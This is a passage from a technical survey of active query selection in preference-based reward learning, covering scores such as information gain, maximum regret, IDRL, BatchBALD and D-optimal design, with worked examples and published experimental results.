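Wilson and colleagues faced the same problem in 2012 with a distribution over policies instead of reward functions. Their model assumes that the person has a target policy in mind and prefers the trajectory closer to what this policy would have done from the same starting state. The program measures how far a trajectory is from the target policy by summing the distances between their states and actions at each step, averaged over the trajectories that the policy could produce. It then uses the probit model to convert the difference between the two trajectories' distances into the probability of each answer, and samples policies from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

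In the first strategy, *Query by Disagreement*, the program draws a starting state and two policies from the posterior. It simulates both policies from that state and measures how far apart their trajectories are on average. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the program shows the person a trajectory from each policy. Otherwise it tries another state, and after a fixed number of failures it uses the state and policies with the largest distance so far. The threshold is set so that, under the noise model, a person whose target differs by that much between the two trajectories has a 95% chance of answering correctly. The threshold makes near-identical pairs rare, which a rule based on votes alone does not do.

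Their second strategy, *Expected Belief Change*, generates a set of candidate queries and estimates how much each would change the posterior. For each possible answer, the program adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all policies. It then averages the two totals, weighting each by the predicted probability of that answer. For two options, the score is twice the average distance between p_m and p̄. In the running example, the scores would be 0.610, 0.039 and 0.032, so this strategy also picks query 1. A pair of identical options would score zero.

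The experiments covered four standard control tasks and used an automated expert with a target policy. The random baseline, which drew pairs of policies from the prior, also learned the target policy in every task. But in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to leave a valley, it needed more than 500 queries to match 50 chosen by Expected Belief Change. Expected Belief Change also had a large advantage in Cart Pole, where a moving cart balances a pole. Many different policies behave almost identically in these two tasks, so random pairs were often hard to distinguish or repeated earlier pairs.

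In the other two tasks, selection helped only slightly. About 25 random queries were enough to find the target for Acrobot, a two-link swinging robot, which left little room for improvement. In the bicycle-balancing task, Wilson and colleagues had restricted the starting states to nearly balanced ones, where good policies are common and easy to tell from bad ones. Expected Belief Change did slightly better than Query by Disagreement in every task except the bicycle, but was about ten times slower. The results suggest that active selection helps most when the typical random query is uninformative.

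### What looking one question ahead guarantees

All of these scores measure only how informative the next answer should be, and the query that scores highest on its own may be a poor start to a series. Suppose a robot arm hands someone a cup, and the reward depends on the speed and height of the movement. The person may prefer more or less of either. Suppose also that there are 16 equally likely weight vectors and that the person never answers a query incorrectly.

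| Sign of the weights | Number of candidates | Candidates with a positive sum of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 4 | 4 |
| Only speed positive | 3 | 2 |
| Only height positive | 3 | 2 |
| Both negative | 6 | 0 |

The pool has three queries. In the speed query, A is one unit faster and equally high. In the height query, A is one unit higher and equally fast. In the combined query, A is one unit faster and one unit higher, so the person picks A if the sum of the two weights is positive. The sum is positive for exactly 8 of the 16 candidates, so the combined query gives 1 bit. The other two queries each split the candidates 7 to 9 and give 0.989 bits.

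A program that looks one question ahead therefore starts with the combined query. If the person picks A, either of the other queries splits the remaining eight candidates 6 to 2. If the person picks B, the split is 7 to 1. Over two questions, the program gains 1.68 bits on average, while the speed and height queries together would have given 1.94 bits. The combined query's answer overlaps with the answers to both of the others, and scoring one query at a time doesn't account for this overlap.

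Such losses are limited if queries have diminishing returns. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) defines this property for choices that depend on earlier answers. A measure of progress is *adaptive submodular* if the expected benefit of a query never rises as the program collects more answers, whatever those answers are. If more answers also never reduce the measure, a program that always picks the query with the highest expected benefit achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible plan would achieve with the same number of queries.

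When people make no mistakes, the total probability of the candidates ruled out by their answers is adaptive submodular. For this case, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) give a bound in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*. The one-step program needs on average at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many queries as the best plan to identify the right candidate, where p is the smallest prior probability of any candidate. For 1,000 equally likely candidates, this worst-case factor is 7.9. Finding a plan with a guarantee that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of candidates is NP-hard.

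For noisy answers, Bıyık and Sadigh cite a guarantee from the 2017 work that one-step selection removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best plan if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. Reaching 90%, for example, takes 2.3 times as many. But volume is a poor measure of learning under the Bradley-Terry model. If a program asks 20 questions that each compare two identical options, every answer halves the weight of every candidate. This removes all but a millionth of the volume, but after rescaling, the posterior is exactly what it was at the start.

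Bıyık and colleagues claim the same kind of guarantee for information gain, but their proof relies on ordinary submodularity, which concerns sets of queries that the program picks in advance. If answers are independent once the reward function is known, the information from a query falls on average as the set grows, but it can still rise after a particular answer. Suppose one candidate reward function has probability 90% and predicts A with 90% probability, while the only other candidate predicts B with 90% probability. The query has an information gain of 0.21 bits. If the person picks B, the two candidates become equally likely, and a second query with the same predictions would gain 0.53 bits. If the person picks A, it would gain only 0.03. Averaged over the two answers by their probability, the second gain is 0.12 bits, which is lower than the first, but adaptive submodularity requires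 that the gain not rise after either answer. The proof therefore doesn't cover a program that chooses each query after seeing the previous answer.

*Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) gives conditions under which choosing each query by its one-step information gain comes close to the best plan, even when answers are noisy and repeating a question would only repeat the mistake. The noise must leave the possible true answers sufficiently distinguishable. If it doesn't, this method can fail to select informative queries.

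The guarantees also change if the program only needs to choose the right decision and several candidates lead to the same one. Golovin and colleagues describe such a case. With 100 equally likely candidates, the first 99 lead to one decision and the last to another, and each of 100 queries checks whether one particular candidate is correct. Asking about the last candidate settles the decision at once. A program that tries to rule out as many candidates as possible scores all 100 queries equally and needs about 50 on average.

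Measuring information about the decision instead fixes this case but creates another problem. Suppose the right decision depends on whether the person's weights for speed and height have the same sign, and all four combinations of signs are equally likely. Learning the sign of one weight leaves the decision at 50–50, so a program that looks only one question ahead calculates zero information gain for both the speed query and the height query, even though the two answers together settle the decision. Golovin and colleagues prove that, with n candidates, this approach can require on the order of n/log(n) times as many queries as the best plan.

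Their alternative, EC², links every two candidates that lead to different decisions and weights each link by the product of the two candidates' probabilities. An answer cuts a link if it rules out at least one of the two candidates. The example with signs has four links of equal weight. Either answer to the speed query rules out two candidates and leaves one link, so the query cuts three quarters of the total weight. This makes it worth asking even though it reveals nothing about the decision yet. The total weight of the cut links is adaptive submodular, and the expected cost of EC² is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times that of the best plan.

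To allow for mistakes, Golovin and colleagues make a separate copy of each candidate for every pattern of answers it could produce, and treat that candidate's copies as one group. This works if mistakes are limited enough for the full set of answers to identify the group. Under the Bradley-Terry model, every candidate can produce every pattern, so even asking every query in the pool wouldn't identify the group with certainty. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) therefore replaces the link-cutting score with one that accounts for noise and still works with one-step selection.

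## Scoring a query by the decisions it would improve

Information gain treats every part of the reward function as equally worth learning. But a robot crossing a room only needs to know enough to choose the right route, and the same route may be best under many reward functions. Queries that only distinguish between those reward functions are wasted, because their answers don't change what the robot does.

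### Different weights, same route

Suppose the room in the running example has only two routes. The direct route has features (1, −1), so it is fast and close to the furniture, and the detour has features (−1, 1). Under the weights (1, 0), the direct route has a reward of 1 and the detour −1. Under (1, 0.5), the rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, so the direct route is still better. The detour is better only under (0, 1).

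Suppose also that, after the earlier answers, (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) each have a probability of 45% and (0, 1) has a probability of 10%, and that the person makes no mistakes from now on. The program can ask query 1 again or a new query 4, in which A is one unit slower but has four more units of clearance.

| Query (difference in speed, clearance) | Weights under which the person picks A | Information gain (bits) | Expected reward of the best route after the answer |
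|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (2, −2) | (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) | 0.47 | 0.775 |
| 4: (−1, 4) | (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) | 0.99 | 0.575 |

Without another question, the robot would take the direct route, with an expected reward of 0.575. Query 4 gives twice as much information as query 1, but the direct route remains the best choice after either answer to query 4. Query 1 has a 10% chance of showing that the person wants the detour.

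In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) found the same pattern in a driving simulation. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors and compared each with the true weights of a simulated person. The errors in the weights varied smoothly, but the errors in the resulting driving fell into a few clusters, because many weight vectors led to nearly the same path.

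### The value of an answer

Decision theory has a direct measure of what a query is worth. Let V(π, w) be the expected total reward of policy π for a person with weights w. The *value of information* of a query is

Σ P(y) × max over π of E[V(π, w) | y] − max over π of E[V(π, w)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers y and E is the average over the posterior. It is the expected reward of the best policy after the answer, minus that of the best policy now. In the example, it is 0.2 for query 1 and 0 for query 4. It can't be negative, because the program can always keep its current policy.

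The maximum inside the sum makes the score slow to compute, because the program must find the best policy for each possible answer. That takes two training runs for every query in the pool. These runs are unnecessary if the robot only has to choose from a short list of known trajectories, as in the example. Like information gain, the score accounts for only the next question and ignores any that might follow.

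In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) tested a related score, proposed by Daniel and colleagues in 2015, that measures how much an answer would change the best policy. Even if the program considers only one hypothetical answer per query, it has to train a policy for every candidate query, which Lindner and colleagues found took too much computation for simulated walking robots. A large change in policy may also bring little improvement, since two very different routes can have almost the same reward.

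### Maximum regret

Wilde and colleagues reduce the computation by finding all the policies in advance. Their score uses *regret*, which is how much worse a trajectory is than the best one for the same person.

1. Before the first question, draw a set of weight vectors at random and find the best trajectory for each.
2. For every pair of weight vectors, w and w′, compute the regret of following the best trajectory for w′ if the true weights are w, and the reverse. Add the two.
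3. Multiply the sum by the posterior probabilities of w and w′.
4. Show the person the two best trajectories of the highest-scoring pair, update the posterior and return to step 2.
5. When the budget runs out, return the best trajectory for the average weights.

In the example, (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) have the same best route, so their regret is zero. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), choosing the wrong route gives a regret of 2 in either direction, and the score is 4 × 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.18. For (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), the score is 3 × 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.135. The program therefore asks the person query 1, which compares the direct route with the detour.

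These scores use differences in reward. Wilde and colleagues instead define regret as a ratio of costs, which only makes sense if all the values have the same sign. They also assume that the person answers correctly 85% of the time, however similar the options are, although they simulated people's answers with the Bradley-Terry model.

The experiments compared maximum regret with information gain over ten queries, and each was repeated 200 times. In the Driver environment, the two methods learned about equally good paths, even though information gain found more accurate weights. In a version with more features, maximum regret found a path close to the best one in three quarters of the runs by the eighth query. With information gain, the median path after ten queries was still about 5% worse for the simulated person than the best one.

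The gap was largest for a mobile robot whose reward function had 19 weights. The robot had to plan a path among 18 areas that a person might want it to use or avoid. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly all runs after five queries. Information gain reached a median error of zero by the eighth query, but its mean error was still about 15%. Both methods chose from the same small set of paths in this task, so the pool doesn't explain the gap.

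The queries chosen by maximum regret were also at least as easy to answer as those chosen by information gain. In Driver, the simulated person's average chance of picking the better option was 94% with maximum regret and 84% with information gain. A pair with high regret has a large difference in reward, so near-identical options score low even though the method doesn't explicitly model difficulty.

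The evidence is less secure than these results suggest, because Lindner and colleagues also tested maximum regret in Driver and it did worse than Wilde and colleagues had reported. Lindner and colleagues measured regret with differences instead of ratios. They suspect the gap comes from how the method was implemented, but they couldn't check because the original code was not public. Maximum regret needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for any weights, and it can compare only complete trajectories that are best for some sampled weights.

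### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling* is a simpler approach that doesn't score queries. The program draws two reward functions from the posterior, finds the best option under each and asks the person to compare the two options. With a fixed pool, it can pick the recorded trajectory with the highest reward under each sampled function, which requires no training.

This method suits cases in which the person has to try every option shown. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, used it to adjust the gait of a powered exoskeleton, whose wearer has to walk with each gait before judging it. The program samples likely favourites, so it soon stops proposing gaits that the wearer dislikes.

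They tested the algorithm on 100 artificial preference functions over a 30 × 30 grid of options, with 150 trials each. Learning was slowest when the program presented two new options at a time, because 150 trials then gave only 75 comparisons, rather than the 149 from comparing each new option with the previous one. In one example, the learned function had a sharp peak around the best option but was inaccurate elsewhere. In a test of step length with three people, the algorithm settled on similar but distinct gaits. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) extends the approach to more gait parameters by searching along one line through the options at a time.

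Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) apply the idea to whole policies in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their program also has to learn how the environment responds to its actions, so it samples a model of the environment along with each reward function. They prove that the average regret of the policies it tries approaches zero in the long run. The proof assumes that the probability of picking A rises linearly with the difference in reward, instead of following the Bradley-Terry curve.

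Thompson sampling can waste questions if the only aim is to learn. In the two-route example, two independent draws favour the same route 82% of the time, which leaves nothing to compare. This happens more often as the posterior narrows.

### Information Directed Reward Learning

Maximum regret and Thompson sampling always build their queries from the options that look best. But the most useful query for choosing between two policies may be about something else, such as a short clip of the one stretch where they differ. Lindner and colleagues' Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) separates the choice of policies from the choice of query.

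1. Draw a few reward functions from the posterior and train a policy for each.
2. Find the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. From all the queries in the pool, ask the one whose answer should give the most information about this difference.
4. Update the posterior, retrain the policies at intervals and return to step 2.
5. At the end, train a policy on the average reward function.

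They illustrate this with a robot that collects food for a person and can ask for ratings of four items. Both plausible routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only needs ratings for the apple and the corn.

With a linear reward and a Gaussian posterior, steps 2 and 3 need only matrix arithmetic. Let v be the difference between the two policies' average feature totals and Σ the covariance of the weights. The difference in total reward then has variance vᵀΣv. If the person's answer is a noisy measurement of w · ψ with noise variance σ², a query reduces this variance by

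(vᵀΣψ)² / (ψᵀΣψ + σ²).

This amount doesn't depend on the person's answer, so the program can compute it beforehand. Lindner and colleagues treat comparisons in the same way, as noisy measurements of a difference in reward.

Suppose the two weights and the noise are independent, each with variance 1. For the direct route and the detour, v is (2, −2) and the variance is 8. Query 1, with ψ = (2, −2), reduces it by 7.1. Query 3, with ψ = (3, 3), doesn't reduce it at all, because the sum of the two weights doesn't affect which route is better. But query 3 gives more information about the weights (2.1 bits, compared with 1.6 for query 1), so a learner that maximizes information gain would choose it.

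One weakness of the score is that it ignores which policy is ahead and by how much. Suppose the estimated difference in reward between two policies has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, while for a second pair the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. IDRL would choose a query about the first pair because its variance is larger. But learning the exact difference for that pair would raise the expected reward by less than 0.001, compared with 0.4 for the second. Drawing the policies from plausible reward functions makes pairs with a clear winner rarer but doesn't rule them out.

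The clearest results come from a simulated corridor, where a robot must move to a goal and stop there. A simulated expert gave numerical ratings to clips from a fixed exploration policy that covered the whole corridor. The table shows the regret of the final policy after 20 queries, so lower is better.

| Selection | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 ± 0.9 | 15 ± 1 |
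| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 0.5 |
| IDRL, policies updated 20 times | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 2.2 ± 0.8 |
| IDRL, policies updated once | 7.6 ± 0.8 | 12 ± 1 |

Information gain did no better than random selection here, because it spread its queries over the whole corridor. IDRL began with clips near the start and moved to clips farther along as the policy improved. With 20 updates, IDRL took about 40 hours to run, compared with two to three hours for the other methods. In Driver, IDRL had only a small advantage over information gain.

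Lindner and colleagues also tested IDRL with a neural network reward on eight standard simulated control tasks, using 1,400 computer-generated comparisons and five runs per task. IDRL learned faster than the other methods on average, and it clearly did better on a hopping robot. But it did worse than random selection on HalfCheetah, a running robot, even though the researchers had tuned its settings on that task. It took about 80 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 20 for the other methods. The clips came from policies that kept changing during training, so this experiment is weaker evidence about selection from a fixed pool.

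### Scoring agreement in behaviour

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer define when two reward functions are close enough by supplying a measure f(w, w′), which is higher when w and w′ lead to more similar behaviour. The best query is the one after which two random draws from the posterior are expected to agree most, according to f.

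As with information gain, the program doesn't have to compute a new posterior for every possible answer. By Bayes' theorem, an answer y multiplies the probability of w by P(y | w)/P(y), and that of w′ by P(y | w′)/P(y). Weighting the result by P(y), the chance of the answer, cancels one of the two divisions and leaves

score = Σ E[P(y | w) P(y | w′) f(w, w′)] / P(y),

where E averages over pairs from the current posterior. The program can therefore score the whole pool with one set of samples.

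For the two-route example, let f be 0 if w and w′ favour the same route and −1 if they don't. The average of f is −0.18 before any question. Query 1 raises it to 0, the highest possible value, while query 4 raises it only to −0.16. If f is instead the logarithm of the posterior probability of w after the answer, the score ranks queries in the same order as information gain. If f were minus the regret, the score would be close to the value of information, but it would require finding one policy per sample instead of one per possible answer.

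Ellis and colleagues tested three measures, none of which requires training a policy. The first checks whether the two reward functions predict the same answers to a list of comparisons. The second compares the probabilities they assign to a list of trajectories, with each probability proportional to exp(R). The third, EPIC distance, ignores changes to a reward function that can't affect which policy is best. The lists can come from the environment where the robot will work, even if the person only answers questions about a different one.

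All three experiments involved such a transfer, with simulated answers, about 95% of which were correct.

- In an artificial task with 15 features, 10 of the features had a different distribution in the new environment.
- In a feeding task, the program learned where to hold a spoon from questions about one robot arm, for use on another.
- In a text task, it learned a measure of writing quality from comments on a Reddit forum about pets' health and applied it to a philosophy forum.

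The new scores beat information gain in all three, by up to 85% according to Ellis and colleagues. But the comparison favours the new scores, because they used data from the new environment that information gain did not, and because the experiments evaluated the learned rewards on the same measures that the scores optimise. The experiments also had no random baseline and did not test whether policies trained on the rewards behaved better. In the text task, the score for predicted answers beat the trajectory score on the measure that the trajectory score optimises, so matching the score to the goal didn't always give the best result.

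### Which goal each score serves

Bıyık and colleagues treat maximum regret and Thompson sampling as methods for a different problem, finding the best trajectory, and include them in their software library mainly for comparison. The scores also differ in how many best policies or trajectories the program has to find.

| Score | Goal | Best policies or trajectories to find |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | An accurate reward function | None |
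| Value of information | The highest expected reward from the next decision | One per possible answer to each query |
| Maximum regret | A trajectory that isn't far from the best | One per sampled weight vector, in advance |
| Thompson sampling | Good options during learning as well as afterwards | Two per question |
| IDRL | The best policy in one environment | A few per update |
| Ellis and colleagues' score | Agreement on a measure that the designer chooses | None, unless the measure needs them |

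The argument for information gain is that the learned weights may be reused in new situations. Suppose the program has asked query 1, the person has picked A, and the robot moves to a second room with a third route, whose features are (0.8, 0). Under (1, 0) the direct route is still the best, but under (1, 0.5) the new route beats it by 0.8 to 0.5. The program can't determine which weights are right, because query 4 wouldn't have improved the decision in the first room and so wasn't asked. In the second room, query 4 has a value of 0.1.

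Lindner and colleagues designed IDRL for a single environment and concede that it may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises. In their small test environments, IDRL found better policies than the other methods, but its reward estimates were usually less accurate over the whole environment.

Wilde and colleagues found more mixed results. They generated 200 estimates of the weights for each of 40 simulated people, and checked how well errors in one driving scenario predicted errors in five others, where the second car started in a different position. The quality of the path in the original scenario was a good predictor (correlation 0.92), while the accuracy of the weights was a poor one (0.28), although estimates that were almost exactly right did lead to the best path in every scenario. So a roughly accurate reward function does not guarantee good behaviour in other scenarios,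 and learning for one scenario can carry over if the others involve the same trade-offs.

Neither measure predicted anything for the mobile robot. Each weight concerns one area of the building, so learning to travel between two points reveals little about areas off that route. Ellis and colleagues' score can target such areas if the designer has examples of the journeys the robot will make later. Without such examples, the designer has no basis for deciding which parts of the reward function to ignore, so information gain is the more cautious choice.

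## Selecting several queries at once and deciding when to stop

Asking one question at a time lets the program use every earlier answer, but the person has to wait while it updates the distribution and searches the pool again. If a reward model takes three minutes to retrain, asking 1,000 questions one at a time requires 50 hours of retraining, while asking them in batches of 50 requires one hour. A batch also lets several people answer in parallel, as long as they have the same preferences. But the program has to choose all the questions in a batch before it receives any of the answers.

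### What a near-copy adds

The simplest way to fill a batch of k queries is to take the k with the highest scores. But near-copies of a high-scoring query also score high, so the batch may consist of k nearly identical queries.

If the distribution over weights is Gaussian with covariance Σ, one comparison with feature difference ψ lowers its entropy by about

½ ln(1 + p(1 − p)ψᵀΣψ),

where p is the predicted probability that the person picks A. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Suppose the two weights in the running example are independent with variance 1, and p is 50%. Query 1, with ψ = (2, −2), gains 0.549 nats. A second copy gains only 0.255, because the first answer has already reduced the uncertainty about w1 − w2. A query with ψ = (2, 2) still gains 0.549, because its answer depends on w1 + w2. Ten copies of query 1 gain 1.52 nats in total, while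 five copies of each query gain 2.40.

The formula overstates the gains because it assumes that every plausible weight vector makes the answer equally hard to predict. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the exact gains are 0.32 nats for the first copy, 0.18 for the second copy and 0.32 for the different query, so the second copy still adds less than either of the others.

### Five ways to fill a batch

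Checking every possible batch is impractical. Even if the program first narrows the pool to the 200 highest-scoring queries, there are about 2.25 × 10^16 ways to choose ten. Bıyık and Sadigh proposed four shortcuts in 2018 and, with two co-authors, added a fifth in a 2019 preprint. Bıyık and colleagues describe all five in their 2024 paper. Choosing two queries from a pool of three is enough to show how the shortcuts differ.

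| Feature difference | Gain on its own (nats) | Gain after asking (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 0.549 | – |
| (1.9, −1.9) | 0.516 | 0.236 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.377 | 0.377 |

*Greedy selection* takes the highest-scoring queries and ignores overlap between them, so it picks (2, −2) and (1.9, −1.9). The best batch is (2, −2) and (1.5, 1.5).

*Medoid selection* groups the 200 best queries into k clusters by the distance between their feature differences. It then takes the medoid of each cluster, the query with the smallest average distance to the others in that cluster. This keeps the batch varied, but the medoid may not be the most informative query in its cluster.

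*Boundary medoid selection* first discards every query in the interior of the cloud of feature differences, then clusters the rest, which lie on its outer surface and are further apart. Bıyık and colleagues note in the description of their software library that finding this surface can take too much computation.

*Successive elimination* finds the two queries closest together, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until k remain. In the example, it drops (1.9, −1.9) and keeps the best batch.

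The fifth method uses a *determinantal point process* (DPP), a probability distribution over sets that favours varied ones. In its simplest form, the probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of a matrix with entries

L_ij = q_i q_j exp(−‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖² / 2σ²),

where q_i is the score of query i and σ sets how close two queries must be to count as similar. For two queries, the determinant is q1²q2²(1 − s²), where s is the exponential term. The term s is close to 1 for near-copies, so their determinant is close to zero. With σ = 1, the DPP rates (2, −2) with (1.5, 1.5) about 27 times as probable as (2, −2) with (1.9, −1.9). Finding the most probable batch is NP-hard, so the program adds one query at a time, always choosing the one that gives the largest determinant.

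Distance can be a misleading measure of redundancy. The differences (2, −2) and (−2, 2) describe the same question with the options swapped, but they are 5.66 apart, so all four methods that use distance would treat them as very different. The designer can mostly prevent this by ordering the options in every pair by the same rule, such as putting the faster crossing first.

### How the batches performed

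Biyik and colleagues compared the methods on five simulated tasks with batches of ten and a pool of 500,000 random pairs. For each task, they simulated 100 people with different reward weights who never made mistakes. Each person answered 60 queries, or 90 in the spacecraft-landing task, which had more features. The DPP learned the weights best on every task except spacecraft landing, where successive elimination did best. Successive elimination came second overall, and greedy selection came last. A general-purpose search for the batch with the most joint information, given as much computing time as the slowest of the five methods, came third.

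All the batch methods took about three to four seconds per query, while constructing queries one at a time took 36 to 146 seconds per query on the four tasks where it was feasible. In the 2018 experiments, the times were about four to six seconds for the batch methods and 79 to 189 seconds for one-at-a-time construction.

These times don't isolate the effect of batching, because the one-at-a-time method constructed its queries while the others chose from a pool. Choosing a batch of ten took roughly 30 seconds, most of it probably spent sampling weights and scoring the pool. Picking queries one at a time from the same pool would mean repeating this work for every query. Batching would therefore account for nearly all of the time saved on the driving task, where constructing a query took 36 seconds. For a swimming robot, where it took 146 seconds, using a pool would also account for a large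 part of the saving.

Selecting queries in batches usually yields less learning per query than selecting them one at a time. In an artificial linear system with noisy answers, Bıyık and Sadigh found that the one-at-a-time method learned the most from a given number of queries and random selection the least, with the batch methods in between. On two other tasks, the one-at-a-time method did badly, probably because its search for new queries got stuck. During the first four minutes of computation, the DPP batch method learned faster than both the one-at-a-time method and random selection.

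Ten people answered 150 queries each on the driving task and on a throwing task, with batches chosen by successive elimination. Judging by the resulting behaviour, about 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for sensible throws. The study shows that the method works with people, but it doesn't show how many answers the selection saved because there was no comparison with randomly chosen queries.

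Bıyık and Sadigh also prove a guarantee for greedy selection and successive elimination. Both methods always keep the highest-scoring query, and the proof assumes that the rest of the batch contributes nothing. With batches of ten, removing 90% as much volume as the best plan might therefore take 23 times as many queries. Both papers suggest starting with small batches and increasing their size, because the early queries are the most informative.

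### Scoring the batch as a whole

A program can also measure the overlap directly. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, score a batch by the information that all its answers would give together:

H(y1, …, yk) − Σ average of H(yi given w),

where y1 to yk are the answers and H is entropy. The noise terms add up because the answers are independent once the reward function is known. With the three candidate weight vectors of the running example, two copies of query 1 have an information gain of 0.35 bits each. Adding the separate scores gives 0.70 bits, but the joint score is only 0.56.

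The program builds the batch by repeatedly adding the query that raises the joint score most. Because it chooses the whole batch before receiving any answers, ordinary submodularity is enough to guarantee that the batch provides at least 63% of the information that the best batch of the same size would.

Computing the first term exactly requires the probability of every possible pattern of answers. Each comparison has two possible answers, so a batch of ten has 1,024 patterns and a batch of 20 has more than a million. Kirsch and colleagues worked with images that could have ten or more labels, so they computed the term exactly for only about the first four items and used 10,000 random patterns after that. With comparisons, 10,000 patterns would be enough to compute the term exactly for up to 13 queries. For larger batches, *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii,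 Kotova and Panov, 2023) presents an approximation that needs less computation.

The number of sampled reward functions also limits a batch's joint score. With a five-network ensemble, the score can't exceed log2(5), or about 2.3 bits, because that is the most uncertainty five samples can represent. After a few queries, every remaining candidate would seem to add almost nothing, and the algorithm would choose the rest of the batch almost arbitrarily. With 100 samples, the limit is 6.6 bits.

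*BatchBALD* reports experiments on image classification. In one, the pool contained three slightly different copies of every handwritten digit. Choosing the ten digits with the highest individual information gain did worse than random selection, while joint scoring still did well. Without the copies, joint scoring reached 90% accuracy with a median of 90 labels, compared with 120 for individual scoring. To reach 95%, joint scoring needed 200 labels and individual scoring needed 250.

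### D-optimal design

With a Gaussian posterior, the program doesn't have to list patterns of answers. It uses the *information matrix*, which is the sum from the last-layer Laplace approximation without the prior term,

M = Σ p(1 − p)ψψᵀ.

*D-optimal design*, a method from classical statistics, chooses the set of queries whose matrix has the largest determinant. According to *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), this minimises the volume of the confidence region around the estimated weights. In the example with two independent weights, the program adds the prior to M and compares the determinants, which are 5 for two copies of (2, −2) and 9 for (2, −2) with (2, 2). Half the logarithms of these determinants are 0.805 and 1.099, which match the total entropy reductions calculated earlier. Swapping the options in a pair doesn't change ψψᵀ, so this method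 treats swapped copies as redundant.

The factor p(1 − p) favors pairs whose answers are hard to predict, while ψψᵀ favors pairs whose options are far apart. If there is only one weight, equal to 1, a pair with a feature difference of x contributes x²p(1 − p). This is highest at x = 2.4, where the person picks the better option 92% of the time. At x = 0.1, the answer is almost a coin toss, but the contribution is about 170 times smaller. Some designs leave out p(1 − p), and *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that such designs aren't guaranteed to be optimal.

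*Reviving The Classics* applies D-optimal design to reward models for language models. The reward model is a small network that takes a numerical representation of a prompt and response, and the design uses the outputs of the network's last hidden layer as features. In every round, the program drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, and the selection methods chose from 20,000 random pairs, each containing two responses to the same prompt. Existing reward models, not people, supplied the preferences.

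Finding the best set exactly would again take too long, so the program calculates how much slightly reducing each pair's weight would change the determinant for the whole pool, and selects the pairs with the largest effect. The effect is proportional to p(1 − p)ψᵀM⁻¹ψ, with M computed over the whole pool. Pairs that test rare directions therefore score high. But the program scores each pair separately, so two copies of an unusual pair get the same high score and it may select both.

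The experiments, each run five times, compared eight selection methods across three language models, using prompts from one dataset about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. D-optimal design and a version that adds the information from earlier answers to the matrix ranked new responses better than the other methods, including BatchBALD and answer entropy, and their results varied less. Across batch sizes from 125 to 1,000 pairs, both worked better with smaller batches, while the other methods showed no clear trend. Small batches were practical because retraining the reward model on 10,000 answers took only a few minutes. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts made every method more efficient and helped answer entropy the most. According to the paper, the design depends on an informative representation of the text.

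### Pairs whose order is still unclear

D-optimal design aims to reduce uncertainty about all the weights. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes questions if the goal is to predict which option in each pair people prefer. Suppose the estimated reward difference is 3 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.6 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so it is already clear which option is better. The second range includes zero, so either option could be better.

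Their simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the highest value of

width − |estimated reward difference|,

where the width is the "±" part. The scores here are −1.5 and 0.4, so it chooses the second pair. In practice, this rule combines a preference for uncertain estimates with a preference for predicted answers close to 50%.

A more elaborate algorithm is guaranteed to order every pair in the pool correctly with a probability the designer chooses. It works in rounds, dividing its questions to reduce the largest ratio of width to reward difference among pairs whose order is not yet clear. The number of answers it needs depends on how difficult the pool is, whereas earlier guarantees only covered the worst case.

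Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method that gives the same guarantee. If no reward difference exceeds B, the main term in their own bound is within a constant factor of this lower bound, ignoring logarithmic factors. The constant is about 1.2 for B = 2 and 19 for B = 5. The comparison leaves out the other terms in their bound, including the term for an initial round of questions.

The guarantee needs several assumptions:

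- The reward is linear in known features.
- People answer according to the assumed model, with no exact ties.
- The program knows a lower limit on how sensitive the answers are to changes in reward.
- Asking the same question again gives a new, independent answer.

The last assumption matters because the algorithm repeats questions, and at the end it asks its whole collection again. The proof requires this final round because the confidence interval is valid only if earlier answers did not influence the choice of questions. A person who remembers an earlier answer would probably repeat it.

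For the simpler algorithm, Zhao and Jun analyse an example with d independent features, in which each pair tests one feature. One reward difference is ε and the others are 1. A method that uses only widths needs a number of answers proportional to d/ε², while theirs needs d + 1/ε². With 20 features and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 compared with 120, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, 100 of the 120 are used to order two nearly equal options. If the program only has to choose a good policy, confusing those two would do little harm.

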